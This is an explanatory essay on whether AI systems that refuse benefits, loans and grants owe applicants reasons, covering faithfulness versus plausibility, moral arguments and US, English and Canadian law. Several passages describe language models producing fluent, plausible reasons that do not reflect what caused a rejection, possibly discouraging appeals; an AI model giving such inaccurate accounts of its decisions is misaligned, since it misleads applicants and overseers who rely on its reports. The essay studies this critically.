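# Should AI Systems That Allocate Funding Have to Explain Their Rejections?

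## What does it mean for an AI system to reject an application and explain why?

Public agencies, banks and research funders reject many applications for money with the help of software. Some programs check applications against fixed rules, others score them statistically, and newer ones read them with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Administrative and credit law have long dealt with the question of whether applicants should get reasons for a refusal. AI makes the question harder because the people who send the refusal may not know what produced it, and a language model can write a fluent reason whether or not that reason affected the outcome.

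### Benefits, loans and grants

A benefit is an entitlement. Legislation sets out who qualifies, and everyone who meets the conditions should get the money, however many others qualify. Officials may need judgement to decide, for example, whether two people live as a couple, but in principle each claim has a right answer.

A lender has to predict whether an applicant will repay. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, the German credit agency SCHUFA does this by assigning the person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that they will behave as the group did. Part of the reason for a refused loan is therefore how other people behaved.

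Grant applicants compete for limited money. A proposal can meet every published criterion and still be rejected because others ranked higher, so part of the reason lies in competing proposals that the applicant will never see.

These differences affect what counts as a wrongful rejection, meaning the refusal of an applicant who should have been accepted under the programme's own rules or aims. If a benefit is wrongly refused, a second official can usually find the mistake by checking the facts against the rules. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, which would have been the best evidence. For grants, expert reviewers may disagree about merit, and the rejected project may never happen.

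### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest systems apply rules that a programmer has coded from a scheme's conditions. They return the same answer for the same facts until someone edits the rules. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a study of AI in US public benefits, gives two examples: programs that compare records from several databases, and assessments that score applicants to determine what they receive.

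To build a statistical scoring model, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure finds the input weights that best predict those outcomes. One example is the Advances Model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to Counsel, the magazine for barristers, the department trained it on past fraudulent claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model gives each new claim a risk score, and staff review claims that score above a threshold.

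A language model takes in the application itself, such as a project proposal, a covering letter or a bank statement, and returns a written summary, grade or recommendation. Its operator can tell it which criteria to use but does not set a weight for each fact, and any phrase in the document might influence the result.

Official guidance in Britain and Canada leaves some of the simplest systems outside the rules on automated decisions. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats a machine that accepts or rejects payment cards according to a preset list as carrying out a human's decision, but a system that evaluates personal information as making one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated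 Decision-Making* similarly exempts a program that enforces a minimum age of 18 where regulations plainly require it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, who write for advocacy organisations, include coded rules in their definition of AI because programmers can mistranslate a rule, the input data can be wrong, and nobody is left to notice an unusual case. Their definition is more useful to rejected applicants. Coded rules are the easiest kind of system to explain, since the operator can name the rule that led to a rejection, but they can still reject the wrong person.

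What a system is built from does not settle what job it does. The Canadian guide lists the jobs, and it counts all of these as partial or full automation:

- summarising a client's information for the officer who will determine eligibility;
- sorting or scoring applications, including triage, a first sorting that decides which go on to full consideration and which the agency refuses or sets aside;
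- recommending approval or denial;
- making an intermediate or final decision.

Even summarising, which looks the most harmless of these, can lead to a rejection. An officer who relies on a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter may refuse a claim because of the omission, and neither the officer nor the claimant would know.

### When a recommendation amounts to a decision

Agencies often respond to criticism of such systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In the German case, a woman whom the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA likewise maintained that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

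The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. It was also concerned that if only the bank counted as making the decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain the logic behind it to the applicant, and the bank, which would have to, generally would not have the information.

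A high rate of agreement suggests that the reviewer isn't exercising judgment, but it doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer would also accept most of an accurate system's recommendations. Under the ICO's draft guidance, for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, weigh the relevant facts, and act before the decision takes effect. This applies to every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

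People find this standard hard to meet. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn of automation bias, an overreliance on algorithmic advice even when other sources give warning signals. Rejected applicants may also get less human review than successful ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes a hiring manager who weighs up the scores and answers of successful candidates but rejects low scorers with a click. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated. A funder that reads its shortlist closely but never opens the other applications would be in much the same position, since only its awards would be human decisions.

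### Four things called an explanation

Suppose a city runs an emergency rent fund. A household qualifies if its income last month was under £2,000, not counting gifts from relatives. A tenant who earned £1,700 applies. A language model reads her bank statement, counts a £600 gift from her sister as income, calculates a total of £2,300 and recommends refusal. A caseworker accepts the recommendation with a click. The city could then send her one of four letters.

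| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | What the letter would say |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the output | What led the system to this result? | "The system counted £600 from your sister as income, which brought your total to £2,300." |
| Justification | Why is refusal right under the rules? | "The fund helps only households with income under £2,000, and yours was higher." |
| Advice | What would have to be different? | "With £400 less paid into your account last month, you would have qualified." |
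| General account | How does the process work? | "Software compares bank statements with the income limit, and a caseworker confirms the result." |

The first sentence is true, and it is the one she can use to win an appeal, because it shows that the city counted money its own rules exclude. The justification is false, and nothing in these facts could justify the rejection, so the rejection is wrongful. The advice correctly describes how the system would have behaved, but to follow it she would have to turn down her sister's help to meet a condition the fund does not have. The general account is accurate and would be the same in every letter the city sends.

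Suppose the fund also excludes rents above £1,500, her rent is £1,600, and neither the model nor the caseworker checked. The refusal would then be correct, and "Your rent is above our limit" would be a sound justification, but her rent would still not be the cause of the refusal. If she moved to a home with rent below the limit and applied again during a month when her sister helped out, the system would wrongly refuse her.

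Researchers use "explanation" and "justification" in conflicting ways. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, says that a justification shows why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats explanation as one part of justification. Keeping the two terms separate suits automated rejections better, because the caseworker or letter template that supplies the rule is often not what produced the result.

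Some institutions explain in general how their systems make decisions but not why they decided a particular case as they did. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors or their weights. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development, which administers benefits, has an *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, last reviewed in 2026. The ministry must tell each affected person the outcome, who is accountable, how to appeal, and, in general terms, how automation produced the decision. This list does not include the facts in the person's own file that settled the case.

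### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of the first kind can be wrong, and a reader may be unable to tell. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

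Many explanations of AI decisions are post hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component decides and a second, trained on examples of written explanations, writes the reason. The second component learns to write what sound like good reasons, but these may not reflect how the first one made its decision. A post hoc explanation may still be faithful to the decision process, but someone has to check that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same check for models that their designers describe as inherently interpretable.

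They also argue that people cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because a reader's approval measures plausibility. One alternative is erasure, which means removing whatever the explanation names as decisive and seeing whether the output changes. In the rent case, deleting the sister's £600 should turn the refusal into an acceptance, while deleting the rent figure should change nothing, which would show that the rent explanation is unfaithful. Such tests assume that each input contributes independently, which is often untrue. If the sister had sent £600 twice, removing either payment would leave the total at £2,300 and the refusal in place, although both payments contributed.

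Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any explanation short enough to use leaves something out. They propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reported that the field had no agreed metric and that work on language models overemphasised plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions.

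For applicants, a plausible reason that does not reflect how the system decided may be worse than no reason. A tenant who is told that her income was too high may believe it, whereas without a reason she might have appealed to find one out. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that a decision-maker can offer a rational-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision in order to discourage the recipient from contesting it. An automated system could discourage appeals in the same way without anyone intending it.

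### Current use

Most of the AI systems that benefits agencies have publicly described flag cases for staff and do not issue refusals. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek report by Blake, covers several US states that use AI on food assistance cases. Michigan's tool looks for errors before staff approve a case, and it carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Nevada's gives potential errors a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely ones. Officials in both states say that caseworkers make every eligibility decision, but Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case incorrectly. States also have a stronger financial incentive to avoid payment errors than to avoid wrongful denials. Most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom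 a state wrongly denied.

British officials give similar assurances. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all decisions. The department had told Parliament a month earlier, in the written answer *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This does not rule out using a model to choose which claims staff look at first. New Zealand fully automates some outcomes, such as renewing an unemployment benefit when the person meets all the criteria and there are no issues. Automating only approvals avoids much of the problem, because people who are approved don't need to be given reasons.

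Automatic refusal is most familiar in lending, and the ICO's draft uses a refused online credit application as a standard example of a significant automated decision. There is little recent public evidence on how many lenders refuse applicants without human review.

Research funders are the most cautious. DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, brought together more than 40 funder representatives in March 2026. Most of their organisations prohibit AI in scientific triage, though a few funders elsewhere, such as Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, have used models to help with the initial screening of applications. Several organisations at the meeting use AI for administrative matching, and one has found that machine learning could match applications with assessors better while managing conflicts of interest. The participants considered administrative uses low-risk, but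 matching can still affect the outcome, since a proposal's score may depend on who reads it.

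## Why might a rejected applicant be owed reasons?

The law on giving reasons varies by country and by the kind of funding, but the moral arguments for giving them are much the same everywhere. The five main arguments do not all support the same duty. In the rent example, some imply that the city should tell the tenant why her claim failed, while others imply only that it should be able to give the public an accurate account of its system.

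### Exposing mistakes

The simplest argument is that reasons help applicants correct mistakes. Every system wrongly refuses some people, and the applicant often knows something that would reveal the mistake, for example that the £600 came from her sister. But she can't tell that this fact matters unless she learns why she was refused. Funders who want to apply their own rules correctly should therefore tell her.

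How much detail the tenant needs depends on whether the mistake is in the rule or in how it was applied to her. In Australia, an automated system called Robodebt sent debt notices to people it calculated had been overpaid benefits. As the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the program took a person's annual income and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. The program would credit her with A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and conclude that she had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken notices without an explanation of their own case, because the method itself was wrong. The rent fund's rule is sound, but the software misapplied it to one bank statement, so the tenant needs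 a reason specific to her.

Even a specific reason may not help an applicant who can't see what is wrong with it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none of them. After a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what to do with the score. She argues that decision-makers should also say why they consider a factor relevant. An applicant rejected over her credit score can argue back once she knows that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

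### Planning and speaking up

Vredenburgh's main argument covers more than mistakes. It rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to find one's way through their rules. In outline:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them.
2. Opaque rules and opaque software threaten that interest.
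3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to them.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. An explanation simple enough to follow may leave out what matters, an accurate one may be too complicated to use, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. *The social construction of algorithms and the limits of algorithmic transparency* (Heiland and Sommer, 2025) draws on a study of food delivery workers and concludes that transparency often fails to give people practical understanding or meaningful agency.

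Vredenburgh replies that decision-makers need only describe their rules at a high level, and that applicants should have free experts to help them use the description. She cites Indiana, where the state automated welfare eligibility and claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate". A state senator complained that claimants could previously have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many such notices may also spot a pattern that no single claimant could.

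This is a good answer to the problem of complexity, but somebody has to pay the advisers, and the right would be much less useful without them. It also changes what the applicant gets. For planning, Vredenburgh wants people to know what generally leads to a good outcome, such as which habits help borrowers repay, rather than what caused a particular decision. The tenant could know all of that and still not learn about the £600. The planning argument therefore supports clear public rules and good advice more strongly than it supports a personal reason in every letter.

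### Respect

An applicant with no mistake to correct and no plan to reapply may still feel slighted by a rejection that comes without reasons. *The Conversive Theory of Respect* (Pettit, 2021) would explain why. People can use language to give one another reasons, and for Pettit, respecting someone means being committed to influencing them in that way instead of by whatever means happen to work. A funder that rejects an applicant and expects her to accept the decision is trying to influence her, and if it gives no reason, it relies on its control of the money.

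A rejected applicant can fairly expect reasons when the funder has asked for her bank statements or for a proposal that took her weeks to write, because she has given her own reasons at the funder's invitation. One could object that the funder isn't trying to persuade her of anything and is only keeping its money, as people do every day without insulting anyone, but this objection seems stronger when she has sent only a two-line request.

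Respect also limits what a funder may tell a rejected applicant. If the funder has a language model compose a convincing reason to keep her quiet, it uses the kind of influence that Pettit contrasts with respect. A funder that doesn't know why its system rejected her would treat her better by admitting that.

### Discipline for the decision-maker

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* that a reason is broader than the decision it supports. If the city refuses a tenant because "gifts count as income", it has taken a position on everyone who receives gifts and committed itself, though not irrevocably, to treating them alike. The next applicant can hold it to that. An official who expects this has a motive to look for a reason she would be willing to apply again, and sometimes she won't find one.

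The commitment has a drawback, because an official who writes down a reason in the first case about gifts constrains her colleagues in cases nobody has considered yet, such as that of a student whose parents pay her rent every month. People can also decide responsibly without giving reasons, as juries in common-law countries usually do in serious cases.

If one program calculates a score and another writes the letter afterwards, writing the letter can't make the scoring more careful. Requiring reasons can then only make the people who buy, test and run the system more careful. If every letter has to state which income the city counted, staff need software that records it, and anyone who reads a hundred letters about money from relatives will probably notice the fault. This works only if the letters accurately describe the scoring and somebody at the city reads them.

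### Public power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is concerned less with the applicant than with the public. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems that distribute welfare or judge creditworthiness give some people new or greater power over others.
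2. Good aims do not generally make such power permissible. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
3. Procedure and authority both depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community can find out whether the powerful have met these conditions.
4. They can find out only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

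To support the third step, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter can't show that he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give him authority.

A sound justification would not be enough for Lazar, because it need not tell the public anything about how the city decides.

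On this argument, however, the city owes its explanation primarily to the political community. Lazar asks that the city be able to explain its decisions when called on, and an account of the whole system may be enough. The tenant might then be told only that a committee of elected representatives has examined the software. She has a better claim under Lazar's second step, because he thinks proper procedure includes letting people who face an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons and mount a defence.

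### The case against requiring reasons

Writing reasons takes time. If a caseworker spends fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 refusals, the city loses 250 hours, and other applicants, including tenants who qualify, wait longer for an answer. Software can write a letter in seconds, and Vredenburgh describes explanations of algorithms as cheap, but it still takes work to check that they accurately reflect how the algorithm reached its decision.

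A second worry is that the easiest model to explain may make more mistakes. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI in decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could explain them fully, even if that meant delaying its use. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that such a rule could keep better systems out of the fields that have most to gain from them.

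Lazar considers a similar objection from medicine, where a patient would sensibly choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can show whether a treatment works, and that the patient usually has grounds to trust her doctor, who shares her aims. An applicant often has no such grounds to trust a lender or a benefits agency. Giving reasons also doesn't always conflict with accuracy. Legislation sets the income limit for a benefit, for example, so a program loses no accuracy by applying that limit openly.

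Reasons can also mislead. Klenk (2023) argues that disclosing the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative. On Klenk's "indifference view", roughly, people manipulate others when they choose a message for its effect and don't care whether it helps anyone see the real reasons. An agency that judged its refusal letters by how few appeals followed would fit that description, even if nobody there intended to deceive. Vredenburgh concedes that a misleading simplification can give people an illusion of understanding. This risk of misleading applicants is a good reason to require faithful explanations, but if an agency can't supply them, it counts against requiring any explanation.

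Some critics would test AI systems instead of asking them for reasons. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. A research team featured in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, thinks a solid record of good decisions would ease concerns about an algorithm, as it would about a person.

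Validation of this kind finds faults that no individual applicant could. It is practical for benefits, because officials can recheck a random sample of refusals, but lenders have no such check on the people they refuse. A good overall record also doesn't show whether a particular decision was right. If a system correctly accepts 98 percent of 10,000 people who qualify, it wrongly refuses the other 200, and none of them can tell from that figure that their refusal was a mistake.

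### Should machines meet a stricter standard than people?

Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they object that many proposals would require access to an algorithm's inner workings, which nobody demands of a human official. For example, if someone stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision, and a record of her brain activity would not improve the explanation. They want algorithms' decisions explained at the same everyday level, for instance by stating which factors counted and what would have changed the result. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that revealing an algorithm's workings is not the best way to secure fairness or to help people contest decisions.

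Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the position of Zerilli and colleagues, which it restates as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The first premise depends partly on how well people know their own reasons. The classic evidence that they often don't is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested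 it.

In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had said Tide, students talked about the box or their mothers' laundry. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. So even a person's sincere explanation may be plausible without describing what actually caused the choice.

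They admitted to choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, and accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a person's deliberation with the deliberation itself. On that view, a shopper could describe her thinking accurately and still not know what had influenced it.

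In newer experiments, people have shown more insight into their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants in the main task made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and real weights was at least 0.80 in both studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that the participants had some direct insight. But the researchers asked only about attributes on the screen, so the task could not show whether people notice an influence like position. A caseworker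 can probably say how she weighed the items on her checklist, but if she is harsher before lunch, she may not know it.

Hill's second premise is the weaker one. If caseworkers and software are both opaque, perhaps we should expect better explanations of both. Philosophers who defend a stricter standard for machines add that designers bear more responsibility for software because they choose how it works, whereas nobody chooses how a human brain works. They also think that everyday explanations sometimes leave out the important cause. In a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, the stability software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle. It is more useful to explain that the designers had let the software depend heavily on a single sensor than to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. Some models also combine their inputs in ways that correspond to no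 everyday concept, so nobody can accurately state their "beliefs".

Lazar's answer to the problem of human opacity is the most practical one for refusals of money. An institution can report which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide, without knowing anyone's private motives. Both a caseworker and a program can meet that standard. It is fair to ask for one more thing from the program, because the city can delete the £600 and run the claim again, whereas a caseworker can't forget the first bank statement and decide afresh.

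### An entitlement, a loan and a gift

The five arguments apply unequally to different kinds of money.

| Argument | Legal entitlement | Private loan | Charitable gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing mistakes | Strong, because officials can check facts against rules | Strong for wrong data, weak for a wrong prediction | Applies if the charity has published criteria |
| Planning and speaking up | Strong | Strong where people depend on credit | Weak unless there is no other source of help |
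| Respect | Applies | Applies | Depends on what the charity asked of applicants |
| Discipline | Strong | Applies, especially against discrimination | Benefits donors more than applicants |
| Public power | Strong | Limited for an ordinary lender | Fails when the money is the donor's own |

All five hold for an entitlement. Vredenburgh would go further here than requiring reasons, and would rule out the opaque procedure altogether where the stakes are high and people have no opportunity to understand how to meet the rules.

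Loans are a harder case. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, which requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for a rejection, but she thinks the duty varies with circumstances. It is more demanding where poorer people need loans to pay for education, and less demanding where banks use different scoring models, so that one bad score doesn't shut a person out everywhere. Lazar separates companies that govern on the public's behalf from those that merely operate with its permission. An ordinary bank is the second kind, and may not have to meet the full procedural standards that bind a public agency. The case for holding a credit agency like SCHUFA to those standards is stronger, because it has far more power over borrowers than any one lender does.

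Lazar exempts some benefits that are "entirely within our gift" from the duty to give reasons. A retired teacher who pays for one student's books doesn't owe the other students in town an explanation. But a foundation that publishes criteria and asks for twenty-page proposals gives applicants grounds to expect that it will apply those criteria. It therefore owes them at least a short, honest reason, even if the reason is that it chose at random among proposals it couldn't rank. If the foundation is handing out government money, it is exercising public power, and applicants can ask of it what they would ask of the state.

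## When does the law require reasons, and what makes them adequate?

Most legal duties to give reasons fall on public bodies. Judges and legislators created the main ones long before agencies used AI, and the duties apply whether a clerk or a program produced the refusal. Most of them don't apply to private funders, though lenders have their own statutory duties. Data protection law and the newer AI laws depend more on how a decision was made than on who made it, so they can apply to banks as well as ministries.

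### Due process in the United States

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this denied recipients due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. Before stopping payments, the city had to give the recipient notice detailing its reasons and a chance to answer them in person. The official deciding the case then had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, though the statement could be short.

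This protection covers only people with a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, as the Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). Hoping to receive the benefit is not enough. If a rent fund must pay every household that qualifies, a tenant can make such a claim. If officials may pay whomever they choose until the money runs out, she probably can't, and neither can most applicants for research grants. The Court has never decided whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it, though several federal appeals courts have held that they do.

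How much procedure a person gets depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand, and the Court ruled against him. It told judges to weigh:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

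Suppose the rent fund belongs to an American city and must pay everyone who qualifies. The tenant argues that due process entitles her to a letter listing the income that the software counted. Her interest is weighty, since she could lose her home. (The Court gave Eldridge's interest less weight because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need.)

For the second factor, suppose the city refuses 1,000 households a year, 60 of them wrongly because the software counted gifts. With a one-line letter, ten of the 60 work out what happened and win an appeal. If an itemised letter raised that to 40, the city would correct 30 more mistakes a year. The third factor depends on how the city built its system. If the software already stores the list of deposits, printing it costs almost nothing, but if a caseworker has to reconstruct each calculation, the letters could take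 hundreds of hours.

The balance favours the itemised letter. A right to an oral hearing before every refusal would be much harder to win, because hearings would cost far more and add little when a bank statement can settle the dispute. This result fits *Mathews*, where Eldridge lost partly because the agency had already told him its reasons, summarised its evidence and let him reply in writing.

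However, the tenant would have trouble proving the second factor. Judges apply the test to cases in general, so one mistaken refusal proves little, and she would need to know how often the software makes mistakes. Only the city could find that out, and it may never have checked.

### Reasons supplied after the event

Federal agencies have a simpler duty under section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. The Act doesn't bind states, cities or private companies.

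A brief statement still has to contain a reason. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), a company asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to excuse it from posting a bond that it said it couldn't afford. The agency replied that the company's affidavit was "not adequately supported". A federal appeals court considered this a conclusion with no reasoning, but it upheld the denial because internal memos written at the time explained it. A court might similarly uphold a rejection sent in an uninformative letter if a log showed what the program counted, even if the applicant never saw the log before suing.

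An agency can't defend a decision in court with a reason it thought of later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, and it based the refusal on earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal and would not consider whether another ground might. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result on new grounds, and won in 1947.

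In the rent case, the city might discover during a lawsuit that the tenant's rent was over its ceiling. A court applying *Chenery* would not uphold the refusal on that basis. It would send the case back, and the city could refuse her again because of the rent. She would still gain the chance to check and contest the new reason. However, *Chenery* governs federal agencies, and each state has its own version of the rule or none.

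English judges take a similar approach. In *ex parte Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council turned down a homeless man because it was not satisfied that he had suffered harassment at his previous home. An official later told the court that he had believed the man, but thought it would have been reasonable for him to stay there. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision, holding that officials may clarify the reasons they gave but generally may not replace them.

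These rules do less to control a language model that writes its reasons immediately. If the model recommends refusal and writes the letter together, nobody can object that the letter came late, but it may still misreport what led to the recommendation. American courts usually accept an agency's stated reason and avoid questioning officials about their thinking. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court compared that reason with records of how officials had reached the decision and found that it seemed "contrived". A tenant who doubts the reasons in her letter would need similar records, such as the model's inputs and outputs, and could have trouble getting a court to order their release.

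### When fairness requires reasons in England

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but a court will impose one where fairness demands it. The leading case, *ex parte Doody* (1993), concerned four men serving life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary set the minimum time each prisoner served, and could depart from the judges' recommendation without telling the prisoner why. The House of Lords held that he had to disclose the substance of the judges' advice and his reasons for departing from it. A prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether he has grounds to challenge the decision.

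In the case closest to grant-making, *ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1994), the court held that a funding council did not have to explain a rating that determined an institute's research funding. A panel in the 1992 national assessment of university research had rated the Institute of Dental Surgery in London 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the institute stood to lose about £270,000.

Mr Justice Sedley accepted that having to give reasons can focus a decision-maker's mind and alert people to unlawful decisions. But it can also force experts to explain judgements that are hard to put into words, and encourage people who lose to search the text for mistakes. Some decisions, such as those about personal liberty, always require reasons because of their subject. Others require them only if the result looks aberrant, and the judges didn't have the academic expertise to say that the result in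 this case did.

A disappointed applicant may therefore need the reasons in order to show that the result is strange enough to require them. The ruling also rests on respect for expert judgement. If software had produced the rating of 2 by adding up scores for publications and income, the council could have printed the breakdown, and it would have been harder to argue that the rating could not be explained. A funder that replaces its panel with a program may not inherit the panel's exemption.

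Parliament has filled much of the gap for benefits decisions. Counsel notes that benefits regulations let claimants get a written explanation of any decision they have a right to appeal. The Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make such decisions but presumes that an official is responsible for the computer.

### What counts as an adequate reason

The usual English test of adequacy comes from a planning case, *South Bucks v Porter* (2004). Linda Porter, a Romany Gypsy in poor health, lived in a mobile home on protected land. A planning inspector gave her permission to stay, and the local council complained that he hadn't explained himself properly. The House of Lords disagreed and set out what reasons must do:

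- They must be intelligible, and must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as he did.
- They must cover the main issues in dispute, but not every relevant consideration.
- They can be brief, with the detail depending on the issues.
- They must not leave substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker got the law wrong.

Someone who challenges the reasons must also show that their inadequacy caused her substantial prejudice.

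"Your income was above our limit" might pass most of this test. It is intelligible and gives the ground of refusal, and the tenant hadn't raised a dispute about gifts that the city needed to answer. Her best argument is that it doesn't let her understand why the city thought her income was £2,300 when she earned £1,700. She could easily show prejudice, because she would have appealed if she had known about the £600.

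The *Porter* test works well when the person who wrote the reasons also made the decision. A judge reading the inspector's letter could fairly assume that it described his thinking. When a caseworker clicks to accept a system's recommendation and a template supplies the letter, a judge can find the letter intelligible, relevant and legally sound even though it doesn't describe what happened. Under most tests of adequacy, courts therefore check whether a letter is plausible more thoroughly than whether it describes how the decision was made, unless the applicant can show how the system behaved.

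Canadian judges examine reasons more closely. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Vavilov* (2019) involved a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, whose citizenship an official had cancelled. The Court held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must justify the result in the reasons given, and it is not enough that someone could justify it. Reviewing judges look for coherent reasoning that deals with the evidence and the person's main arguments, and they expect more when the consequences are severe. They may not repair a flawed decision with their own reasons. A Canadian court could not uphold the city's refusal on the basis of its unused rent ceiling either, unless the judge thought sending the case back would be pointless.

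Canada also has rules specifically for software. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments grade each system by its likely impact. For every system above the lowest grade, they must provide a meaningful explanation whenever they deny someone a benefit or service. The explanation covers the system's role, the client's data, the criteria, the output and the principal factors behind the decision. From such an explanation, the tenant would learn about the £600. For the lowest grade, a page of answers to common questions can be enough. The Directive is a government policy, not a statute, and doesn't apply to provinces or private funders.

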